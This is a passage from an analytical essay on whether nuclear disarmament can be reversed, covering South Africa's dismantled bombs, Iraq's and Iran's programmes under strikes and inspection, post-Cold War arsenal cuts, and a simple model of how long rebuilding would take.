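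Relying on laid-off weapons workers to keep quiet soon proved risky. During the 1990s, a group of them in a dispute over severance pay threatened to disclose what they knew unless they got more money. No leak of weapons designs is known to have followed, but the workers could make the threat only because they still remembered the secrets after the files had been shredded.

South African businessmen sold nuclear equipment abroad. The best-documented sales went through the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that Krisch Engineering supplied equipment to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995 and worked with Tradefin Engineering on equipment for Libya's planned centrifuge plant between 1999 and 2003. In 2004, after Libya had renounced its programme, police raided Tradefin and found the equipment packed in shipping containers.

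Prosecutors dropped the charges against Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, who agreed to give evidence. Gerhard Wisser, the German who ran Krisch, pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended prison sentence, three years of house arrest and an order to forfeit money. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who worked for him, pleaded guilty the following year and also received a suspended sentence.

To some extent, this was the bomb programme's know-how spreading after disarmament. Krisch had reportedly supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme, so its staff had contacts and experience that an ordinary engineering firm would have lacked. But the Pakistani business began in 1986, while South Africa was still building weapons, so unemployment among weapons scientists can't explain it. The Y Plant also used a different process from centrifuges. The network wanted firms that could make precise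 industrial equipment and would not ask questions, and it found others in European and Asian countries that had never had a bomb.

There may have been other sales. Cirincione (2004), an American non-proliferation specialist, mentions reports that the Atomic Energy Corporation secretly sold China equipment from its dismantled plants. If so, the sale would have done less to spread the means of making nuclear weapons than the Libyan deal could have, because China already had them.

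### A course that each government renews

In *Staying the course*, the South African political scientist Joelien Pretorius (2024) treats South Africa's disarmament as a process that later governments could have abandoned, and she thinks it is misleading to ask when it became irreversible. Her approach comes from research on path dependency, which studies how early choices make some later ones easier and others harder.

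The process was most fragile in its early steps. De Klerk had to act while the security threat was receding, and before people who might have wanted to keep the weapons could organise. Pretorius argues that the order and timing of decisions and announcements kept those who could have reversed them from doing so. For example, the government kept the work secret until 1993, so the public debate began only after the weapons had been dismantled. This secrecy might also have wrecked the process if inspectors or journalists had exposed the work first.

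Since then, governments have kept South Africa free of nuclear weapons, both to protect its reputation and on principle. The country helped to persuade other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, signed the treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996, and ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2019. Each step strengthened a reputation for opposing nuclear weapons that a secret bomb would destroy. The African National Congress also disliked the weapon because its opponents had built it to protect apartheid.

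Pretorius found that South African policymakers understood irreversibility narrowly. They take it to mean moving fissile material out of military use and placing it under international safeguards, which they have done, but not giving up the HEU or the right to enrich uranium. She thinks they would go further only as part of a wider move in which the nuclear-armed states did the same.

This is a reasonable bargaining position for a country that has already given up its weapons while others keep thousands. It also means the most visible physical barrier to South African rearmament is a set of cameras and seals, and the uranium would still be there if a government expelled the inspectors.

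### Did the skill fade, leak or stop mattering?

Some of the skill has surely faded. An engineer who was 30 when the Y Plant closed would be 66 or 67 now, and most of the senior staff were older. The drawings are gone, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive concludes that a later government would have to repeat much of the research and development to recreate the arsenal.

For a programme this small, though, repeating the work might not take very long. The original team needed about five years to produce a device that was complete except for its uranium, and its successors would have better computers and machine tools. They would also already have the uranium in a vault, and producing it was what held the first programme back. Perhaps they could do it in two or three years, but this estimate is uncertain because no South African government has tried.

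The cameras at Pelindaba would provide less warning than that estimate suggests. A government could train its team and make every other part of a weapon before it touched the uranium. Inspectors would notice almost at once if the uranium was taken, but by then the government might need only weeks to finish the weapon. For earlier warning, other states would have to detect the preparations through spies, suspicious purchases or a whistle-blower.

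South Africa's first few years after disarming suggest that motive mattered most. When Nelson Mandela became president in 1994, the country had a large stock of weapons uranium, a working enrichment plant and hundreds of former weapons staff still of working age. Lost skill could hardly have stopped it from rebuilding a few bombs. It made no known attempt, because the threat behind the programme had gone and the new government had nothing to gain from reviving it.

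The South African case therefore supports Wilson, who thinks technologies end when people stop wanting them, more than it supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. It doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, since a skill could be fading while nobody needs it. People who say the bomb cannot be uninvented can also fairly point out that South Africa would be well placed to build one again. The country remains disarmed by political choice, which has so far held through five presidents after de Klerk.

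### What seven simple bombs cannot show

South Africa's weapons were about the least demanding kind anyone has built. They only had to fit in a bomber, and South Africa never tested one in a nuclear explosion. Making light missile warheads takes much more skill, so a country that gave them up would probably forget how to make them faster than South Africa forgot how to make its bombs. That country could still fall back on a crude weapon, though, and South Africa's record is more relevant to that possibility.

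The accounting would be far harder in a large country. South Africa had made about a tonne of HEU in a single plant over thirteen years, and the IAEA still needed nearly two years to be satisfied. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by an international group of independent experts, estimates that Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. A 1 per cent error in that figure would be 880 kilograms. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the error could hide enough plutonium for more than a hundred weapons.

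South Africa also had no nuclear-armed neighbour that might cheat, so it could disarm alone, without having to trust anyone or giving a rival the kind of monopoly that Schelling feared. If the United States, Russia and China disarmed, each would want to know what the other two were doing.

Secrecy also made the programme easier to end. Only a few hundred people worked on the bomb at any one time, no town depended on the programme for jobs, and no politician had won votes by promising to keep it. Most South Africans first learned of the weapons from the speech announcing that they had been dismantled.

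## Programmes stopped by force: Iraq and Iran

South Africa's government chose to end its weapons programme, whereas other governments used bombs, sanctions, inspectors and assassins to try to stop those of Iraq and Iran. Any evidence that outsiders can take practical skill away from a state that wants to keep it should come from these two countries. But neither had finished a weapon, so they can show only how a state loses a skill it is still learning.

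### Iraq's unfinished bomb

In the 1970s Iraq bought a French reactor that could have made plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed it at Osirak, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. MacKenzie points out that this left Iraq with uranium enrichment, which most specialists consider the harder route to a bomb. Losing the reactor also compelled Iraq to pursue a more secret uranium programme, according to *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American, British and Australian specialists who searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Seven months after the raid, Iraq's atomic energy commission opened an office for enrichment research.

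Iraq spent heavily on its nuclear weapons programme. It bought specialised equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Japan and several other countries, though customs officers and intelligence services stopped some of the orders. Its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs useful for weapons design. By early 1991 several thousand people were working on the programme. They had produced a few micrograms of enriched uranium and had one centrifuge running on a test stand, as well as at least five bomb designs, each better than the last, but none ready to build.

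Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, so outsiders know more about it than about most such programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the inspectors' findings that Iraq's great weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel", which held back both enrichment and design. Iraq had tried to make up for missing skills by buying ready-made technology, but its engineers still had to work out much of it for themselves. The designers also wanted a bomb light enough for a missile but were not confident they could make one safely, and one inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off his desk.

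Iraq's centrifuge programme is better evidence that the country needed experienced people. Progress was slow until August 1988, when German engineers came to Baghdad with European design data, which the Iraqis immediately copied. More Germans followed, and within two years Iraq had built four machines. But the Germans brought drawings as well as experience, so nobody can say which helped more.

Others doubt that Iraq was so far from success. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* judged that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The dates support this view. Iraq set up a formal weapons programme only in 1987, so the war interrupted it after less than four years. China took about nine years to test its first bomb, so it too would have had none if its programme had been stopped after four. Iraq's managers may have been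 as much to blame as its engineers, as Kemp suspected, and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves thought the programme too ambitious for a country that needed only a crude weapon.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make one bomb from research reactor fuel that was under international inspection. This plan avoided most of the enrichment work, so it is a fairer test of Iraq's other skills. The Survey Group found that Iraq still faced problems with enriching some of the fuel further, recovering the uranium and designing the weapon. The Washington Institute thought the programme could have produced a bomb in 1991 at the earliest. Iraq was therefore short of both skill and material, and its record does not show which shortage would have delayed it longer.

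### Bombs and inspectors, 1991 to 2003

The 1991 bombing wrecked most of the nuclear sites that American planners knew about. It did not hit the main centrifuge laboratory or the site where Iraq planned to make and run centrifuges, because the planners had not found either. They bombed Al Athir, the intended weapons factory, without knowing what it was for.

Inspectors found much of what the bombers had missed. The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear programme, and United Nations sanctions were to stay in place until it did. Iraq at first hid the programme. In the summer of 1991 inspectors seized equipment from its largest enrichment effort, and in September they seized documents about weapons design. They destroyed Al Athir in the spring of 1992. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the programme, defected, and Iraq then handed over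 a large collection of papers and parts.

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had "progressively decayed" afterwards. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed work on fissile material or weapons. To rebuild, Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuges, manufacture thousands of them and learn to run them together. The designer of Iraq's most advanced centrifuge told the group that this was impossible under the conditions of 2002.

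Saddam had tried to prevent this decay. From 1992 Kamel moved the nuclear staff into military companies, often as whole teams. One scientist said the aim was to keep researchers together for a future weapons programme. Some of their new work resembled the old. Chemists at one company practised processes much like those the nuclear programme had needed, and the former head of weapons design later ran a project to build an electromagnetic gun for air defence.

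These measures only partly worked. The economy was collapsing, and the government needed its best engineers to repair the country after the war. A new head of the military industries, appointed in 1997, felt no loyalty to the nuclear veterans and abolished their extra pay. By 1999 conditions at the atomic energy commission were so bad that many scientists were leaving. Saddam, who called the veterans "my people", raised their salaries and forbade them to quit. He also told the commission's chairman to keep nuclear scientists together so that their skills would be available when needed.

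The commission's workshop shows how far its practical abilities had declined. In 2001 and 2002 the commission ordered new machine tools, and the minister for military industries suspected that it was reviving the bomb programme. Staff who chose and installed the tools described them as cheap, badly made and likely to break. A former vice president of the commission said they were meant to restore practical research abilities it had lost, not to improve on what it had.

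It is harder to judge how much skill survived. David Kay, the Survey Group's first leader, told Congress in October 2003 that some key technical groups had remained largely intact. Some of their members believed the government had kept them together to restart the programme, but none could produce an order or a plan. The group's final report, a year later, placed more emphasis on the decay of skills. Both accounts depended on interviews, and the group's *Regime Strategic Intent* acknowledged that prisoners who feared prosecution had reason to play down what they knew. Nobody tested the old designers' skills by asking them to design anything. There is therefore strong evidence that Iraq lost its equipment and working organisation, but weaker evidence that individuals lost their skills. These people had kept working during the twelve years in which an idle aircraft factory would have lost nearly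 all its experience.

### The barrel in the rose garden

In June 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, led American officials to documents and components that he had buried in a barrel in his garden in 1991. The CIA (2003) reported his claim that they were a complete template for rebuilding the programme. Inspectors had interviewed him as recently as 2002, and he had told them nothing. Kay said in The Washington Times (2003) that no normal inspection could have found the barrel.

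Obeidi said he had hidden the material as part of a high-level plan to rebuild once sanctions ended. The Survey Group was less sure. Kamel had ordered a senior scientist in 1991 to keep one set of all the nuclear documents, but the group thought Obeidi had later kept his material in apparent violation of the government's instructions. Another engineer, who had kept papers and parts from a different enrichment method, said the head of the military industries had told him in 1997 to continue related work to preserve the technology.

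Obeidi's copy of the drawings survived about eight years of inspections, the most intrusive yet tried, which is strong support for the claim that the bomb cannot be uninvented. But while the drawings lay in the barrel, Iraq lost the factories, suppliers and teams that could have used them. Obeidi was still alive and free to explain them, so some of his skill had survived along with the documents. Together they might have saved a revived programme a few years of development, but it would still have had to build an industry.

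After the invasion, looters damaged most of the factories that had supported Iraq's largest enrichment effort. Kerr reported in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* that the Iraq Survey Group's last additions to its report, in 2005, listed missing scientists and equipment among the remaining risks.

### Iran before the strikes

By the time it was bombed, Iran had gone much further than Iraq had. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run a secret weapons programme and halted it in 2003, though Iran has always said that its nuclear work is peaceful. In 2015 it agreed to tight limits on enrichment and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

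Assassins had already killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. A fifth scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb in 2010 and soon afterwards became head of the country's atomic energy organisation. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the father of the weapons programme. Iran's parliament responded within days by passing a law that ordered more enrichment and less inspection.

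These killings did not stop Iran's enrichment programme from growing. They may have discouraged or delayed work on weapons, which was Fakhrizadeh's speciality, but outsiders know too little about that work to tell. Diplomatic pressure also provoked Iran at times. After a critical resolution at the International Atomic Energy Agency in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

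### What the strikes destroyed

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. The United States struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan nine days later. Israel said it had killed at least fourteen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, many of them at home in the first hours.

The June 2025 strikes did severe damage to Iran's equipment. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that the strikes put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants that were hit. Inspectors have not returned to those plants, so the estimate must largely reflect the number of machines there before the war rather than a count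 of the wreckage.

Iran may have other sites for nuclear work. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* placed it inside a tunnel complex that the war heavily damaged. The institute also identified a complex under Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site for rebuilding the programme, from centrifuge parts to enrichment.

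The uranium matters even more. When the war began, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. At the agency's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, that is enough for about ten:

440 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10 bombs

The material would need further enrichment for a typical weapon, but most of the enrichment work is already done. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, but did not say what they were. In July 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A month earlier, however, the agency had told its members that it could give no information about the stockpile's size, composition or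 whereabouts, according to All Israel News.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The day before, inspectors had reported regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). They could see the activity in satellite images but could not tell its purpose, which might have been repair, salvage or an attempt to reach buried uranium.

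An interim deal between Iran and the United States later raised hopes that inspections would resume. In June, Grossi insisted that visits were "going to happen", as Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reports. In September he said that inspectors had had almost no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). By mid-November they had still not visited any of the sites bombed in 2025. Outsiders therefore have little independent evidence of how much damage the second war added.

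### Months or years

Almost as soon as the first war ended, officials disagreed about how long it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and Israel's atomic energy commission put the delay at many years. In July 2025 the Pentagon settled on an estimate of one to two years.

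Part of this disagreement is about what Iran would be rebuilding. Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months, but replacing 22,000 of them could still take several years. A state that already had enough 60 per cent enriched uranium for ten bombs would not need 22,000 centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade, so the shorter estimates are more relevant to a small arsenal. But those estimates cover only the material. Iran would also have to make the uranium into a weapon, and no public estimate of how long that would take rests on much evidence.

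Every official who gave a figure had an interest in it. The American and Israeli governments wanted to show that their strikes had succeeded, and the people who leaked the lower estimate may have wanted to show the opposite. The two governments attacked again after only eight months, which suggests that they did not fully trust the longest estimates, although they may have had other reasons for going to war.

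### Can anyone bomb knowledge?

Soon after the June strikes, Grossi told CBS that Iran was technically sophisticated and that nobody could disinvent what it had learned. He concluded that force would not settle the matter for good. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge acquired over decades. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made the same argument about enrichment technology. The argument served his purposes because it implied that further bombing was pointless. It also served Grossi's, because he wanted governments to rely on inspectors.

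Israel replied that it had attacked the knowledge as well as the buildings. Joshua Zarka, its ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that the dead scientists had decades of experience and that losing the whole group would set Iran back by years. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about tacit knowledge, though they were thinking of scientists retiring. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, told the agency he expected the killings to cause some delay, but he also expected the blueprints to survive and a new generation of scientists to work out the rest.

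The best evidence for Grossi's view is the number of people who must know how to enrich uranium. Iraq had only one centrifuge running when its programme stopped, but Iran had spent more than twenty years building and running them, and could not have operated 22,000 with only a few irreplaceable experts. Killing fourteen people could do little to erase a skill that hundreds or thousands of technicians have practised, especially since Kemp found that small teams in many countries had developed basic centrifuges on their own.

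For weapons design, however, Zarka's claim is plausible. If Iran stopped organised work on it in 2003, the people who had done that work were a small, ageing group by 2025, and younger colleagues had learned from them mainly through conversation and related research. Killing most of the group at once damages a programme more than losing its members one by one, because few people are left to train replacements or notice their mistakes. But Zarka offered no public evidence of how many experienced designers survived, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that able newcomers can do much of the theoretical work within a few years. The killings probably delayed any Iranian bomb and made it less certain to work, without making one impossible.

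Killing scientists at home may also have frightened their colleagues away from weapons work, but it gives a government that needs those colleagues a strong reason to hide them better. Nothing published so far shows which effect is larger.

### Slow pressure and sudden destruction

Iraq's skills had twelve years to decay while inspectors, sanctions and poverty kept the government from using them. Bombing alone had not stopped the programme. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq spent the rest of the 1980s building a larger and more secret programme, and after 1991 inspectors had to find the sites that bombers had missed. Iran lost far more equipment and senior scientists within days, but the surviving scientists could resume work immediately if their government wished.

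Neither kind of pressure removed Saddam's motive. The Survey Group judged that he meant to recover his weapons once sanctions ended, chiefly because he feared Iran. It found no written plan and inferred this from his remarks and from what his lieutenants understood him to want. Sanctions gave him a reason to wait, since his first aim was to have them lifted and a discovered bomb programme would have ruined his chances. But that reason was weakening, because by 2000 or 2001 he had found ways round many of the restrictions and money was reaching his scientists again. If the United States had not invaded, Iraq might have begun to recover its skills before it lost them completely.

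The strikes on Iran offered no comparable reward for waiting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) argued that the 2025 war had shown how vulnerable states without nuclear weapons are to attack by states that have them. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that only a bomb would prevent a third war, or that any attempt to build one would start it, particularly as Israel had evidently known where Iran's scientists lived. Which conclusion Iran's leaders have drawn is not publicly known.

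Bombing also affects how soon anyone would notice a new attempt. SIPRI thought the 2025 attacks had undermined their own purpose by ending continuous monitoring. Suppose that before the strikes Iran needed six months to make a bomb, inspectors would have noticed after one, and other governments needed three more to respond. Those governments would have had two months to spare. If the strikes lengthened the work to two years, but nobody noticed for 22 months because the inspectors were gone, the same governments would finish responding a month too late. Spies may well notice sooner, but in principle a longer delay can leave less time to act.

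Lack of information had already done harm in Iraq. Inspectors left at the end of 1998 and did not return for four years. During that time American intelligence agencies came to believe that Saddam was rebuilding his nuclear programme, although his engineers were struggling to equip a workshop. The United States invaded in March 2003, partly to stop Iraq from building a bomb, but Iraq had by then lost most of its ability to make one.

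## What arsenal reductions removed and how long rebuilding would take

Nuclear-armed states have destroyed far more of their own weapons than outsiders have taken from anyone. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly all American or Soviet. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda 2026), puts the number at about 12,187 in January 2026. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths, but much of what a country would need to make new warheads remains.

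### Why the total falls while stockpiles grow

The figure of 12,187 is the total inventory, which counts every intact warhead. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and that number had risen by about 130 in a year. Nearly all the rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement, more than 1,000 in each country. The stockpiles were roughly as follows:

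| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

When a government retires a warhead, the stockpile shrinks but the total stays the same, because the warhead still exists. The total falls only when workers take warheads apart faster than factories add new ones. SIPRI's estimate of the total a year earlier was 12,241, so the changes during 2025 were:

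change in total = change in stockpiles + change in retired warheads
−54 = 131 − 185

Some of the estimated increase of 131 in stockpiles may reflect better information rather than new weapons. Russia accounts for about 90 of it, and Kristensen and Korda raised their Russian estimate partly because they had better information. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, which differs from their estimate by more than the whole year's increase. China's growth is clearer, because it has continued for years and satellite images show the new missile silos.

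According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the total number of nuclear warheads will probably start to rise in the next few years, because dismantling is slowing while countries deploy new weapons faster. The United States dismantled more than 1,300 warheads in 1995 but only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, it would need more than fourteen years to clear a backlog of 1,000.

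### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. No binding agreement has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits, but the United States wanted a better deal that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

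Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Earlier that week Trump had suggested that everyone give up nuclear weapons, as Averre reported in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026). The leaders instead declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An analyst quoted by Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, thought China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations that it considers unfair. By the next day Trump had cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal, as Abdalla reported in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (2026).

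Under the treaty, the two governments also exchanged official figures on their deployed forces, which independent analysts could use to check their estimates. Some of this information was lost before the treaty ended, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Detecting a build-up early now depends more heavily on satellites and spies.

### What the cuts removed

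Arms control treaties have mostly removed missiles, bombers and launchers, which are big enough for satellites to count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 intermediate-range missiles, but each side could first remove the nuclear part of the warhead and keep it. Cliff and colleagues noted in 2011 that no treaty between Washington and Moscow had required either to dismantle a single warhead, and none has since. The two governments dismantled tens of thousands of warheads anyway, mostly without foreign inspectors.

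Uranium blending did more to make the cuts last. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. American monitors could look at containers of parts from dismantled weapons and take certain measurements, as Mayhew and colleagues describe, without learning how the weapons worked. If the uranium was 90 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA assumes, then the agreement disposed of enough for about 18,000 bombs:

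500,000 × 0.90 ÷ 25 = 18,000

Deliveries ended in 2013, and American reactors have since burned most of the fuel. The sale is probably the hardest to reverse of all the steps the two countries took, because Russia would have to enrich new uranium to replace what it sold.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of, because diluting it does not make it unusable in the same way. Governments can burn it in reactors or mix it with highly radioactive waste, but both methods are slow and expensive. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each, but they never settled on a method. The United States gave up on turning its share into reactor fuel and proposed diluting and burying it instead. Russia objected that someone could dig it up again, suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally left in 2025. The dispute over whether disposal would be irreversible is one reason the plutonium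 remained.

### What the cuts left

Arsenals have shrunk much more than the supply of material for rebuilding them. The IPFM estimates that the world still has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms a bomb, the plutonium alone would be enough for nearly 70,000 bombs, about as many warheads as existed in 1986. More than half of the plutonium comes from civilian power programmes and is less suitable for weapons, though still usable.

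The United States also stores more than 10,000 pits from dismantled warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas. In *The changing Russian and US nuclear warhead production complexes*, a SIPRI study of how the two countries shrank their factories after the Cold War, Bukharin warned that a large reserve of warheads and pits could hinder future reductions. He thought Russia still had a larger production complex than it needed, even though it had closed some plants.

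Intact warheads in storage offer a quicker way back to a larger force. About half of the American stockpile is not deployed, and crews could load some of these warheads on to existing missiles and bombers without any new production. SIPRI expects American deployments to grow partly in this way. Retired warheads would generally take more work to return to service, because technicians remove some parts that need regular replacement, but they are still much closer to use than stored uranium.

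Both countries kept their design laboratories open and are now replacing most of their missiles, submarines and bombers, so the people who would rebuild a larger arsenal are already working on the current one.

In 1994 the two governments tried to go further by setting up a working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility. It was supposed to exchange figures on warheads and stop material from dismantled weapons going into new ones, but Russia ended the talks in the autumn of 1995. Mayhew and colleagues found that Russia was more willing to discuss plutonium and uranium than warheads, because it regarded warhead stores as its most sensitive sites. A later project with the IAEA designed a way to check plutonium from weapons without revealing secrets, but the governments never fully put it into practice. Outsiders still cannot count the warheads either country has in storage.

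### Paying the scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists lost much of their pay, and Western governments reasonably feared that some would sell their skills abroad. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who ran one of Russia's two warhead design laboratories, killed himself, apparently in despair at being unable to pay his staff. By then the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia had set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programmes.

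The grants seem to have made scientists less willing to leave. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. A questionnaire is weak evidence of what people would do if offered a job in one of these countries, but few Russian weapons designers are known to have taken such a job.

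The money was meant to stop weapons skills from spreading, but it also unintentionally helped preserve them at Russian institutes. When GAO audited one of the American programmes in 2008, it found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it examined had never claimed any weapons experience. Officials at Russian institutes also told the auditors that the grants helped them recruit and keep younger staff.

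Any large country that disarmed would face the same difficulty. Keeping its designers together in a civilian laboratory would make them easy for inspectors to watch, but it would also preserve the team, which is why Saddam kept his nuclear scientists together. If the designers scattered to universities and private companies, the team would break up, but nobody could keep track of them all. Scattering is probably safer when the country has no material left and other governments can detect new production. Keeping designers together is safer in the first few years, when their knowledge is fresh and some may be short of money.

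### Weapons without a weapons complex

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had nuclear weapons on their territory but could not make any. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and Kazakhstan had about 1,400. Belarus had a few dozen mobile missiles with one warhead each. All three also had smaller battlefield weapons, which went back to Russia by mid-1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and the other two countries in 1996.

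Moscow had kept control of the launch codes for the warheads in Ukraine. Ukraine had good physicists and a factory that built some of the largest Soviet missiles, so its engineers might eventually have bypassed the codes. But it had no enrichment plant or warhead factory, and the warheads would have needed replacement parts as they aged. Sending them to Russia removed a huge arsenal but hardly any warhead-making skill, because Ukraine had little to begin with.

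Removing highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan did more to keep the country disarmed than any loss of know-how could have done. About 600 kilograms remained at a factory there until 1994, when an American team spent weeks on site packing it up and then flew it to the United States.

In return for the three countries giving up the weapons, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect their borders. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine has fifteen power reactors, experienced nuclear engineers and a strong motive to build a weapon, but it is not known to have started a weapons programme. It would have to make its own fissile material under inspection while fighting a war, and the allies it depends on would object.

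Belarus may again host nuclear weapons without having rebuilt anything. SIPRI notes that Russia and Belarus have repeatedly claimed that Russia has deployed nuclear weapons there. If so, Russia supplied the weapons and presumably controls them, and no one could have predicted the deployment from a scale of how hard it is to rearm.

### From a few hours to a decade

Cliff and colleagues invented three countries to work out what each stage of disarmament would leave behind. Country A is a rich Western state with 129 warheads and its own supply of uranium and plutonium. Country B is a developing state with 76 plutonium weapons and no way to enrich uranium. Country C belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has been caught with ten bombs it built in secret.

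If a country takes its warheads off its missiles and stores them, it could put them back within hours or days. If it takes the warheads apart but keeps the pits, it can still rearm fairly quickly, because the pits can go straight into new warheads. Each less reversible step, from destroying the pits to demolishing the plants, adds work it must finish before rearming. If it has also closed every reactor and mine, rearming would take several years and possibly a decade.

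The ten-year estimate is based on how long earlier countries took to build their first weapons in dedicated programmes. Those countries began without experienced designers, so the estimate already allows for a complete loss of weapons skill. It also assumes strong industry, which Country A has. Country B would have to import precision equipment, so rebuilding from the same stage of disarmament would take longer and foreign customs officers would have more chances to detect it.

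The order in which a country disarms also matters. Dismantling a single warhead can take weeks, and destroying the material from thousands of them takes years. If a crisis comes halfway through, the government can put the remaining pits back into weapons. Cliff and colleagues discuss a quicker measure, jamming each pit with tangled wire so that it cannot explode. In principle, workers could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks, and anyone who wanted to use the pits again would have to remake them. A government could also get rid of its plants and spare material before it gives up its last weapons. If it waits until afterwards, a new government that reverses the decision a year later will still have nearly all of those plants and material.

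Country C is difficult in another way, because nobody can be sure it had only ten bombs. If inspectors were in place and its known uranium were gone, it could rearm only by enriching more uranium faster than other governments could respond. Cliff and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they set aside the possibility of hidden stocks, and they wrote before Kemp had shown how many countries developed centrifuges with small teams. Country C has already hidden one enrichment plant, so its neighbours would be unwise to assume it could not hide another.

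### The slowest job sets the date

A disarmed country that wants a bomb has to obtain fissile material, set up workshops to make the parts, and train people who can design the weapon and put it together. As with a first bomb, the slowest job roughly determines when it finishes:

time to rebuild ≈ the longest of (time to get material, time to set up production, time to regain skill)

The threat of outside action can deter a government from rebuilding only if other countries would notice and respond before it finished. The following numbers are invented. In every case, the workshops take 24 months to set up, and other governments need 18 months to respond after noticing. They notice after 12 months if the country has to make new material, because that work is the hardest to hide, and after 18 months if it does not.

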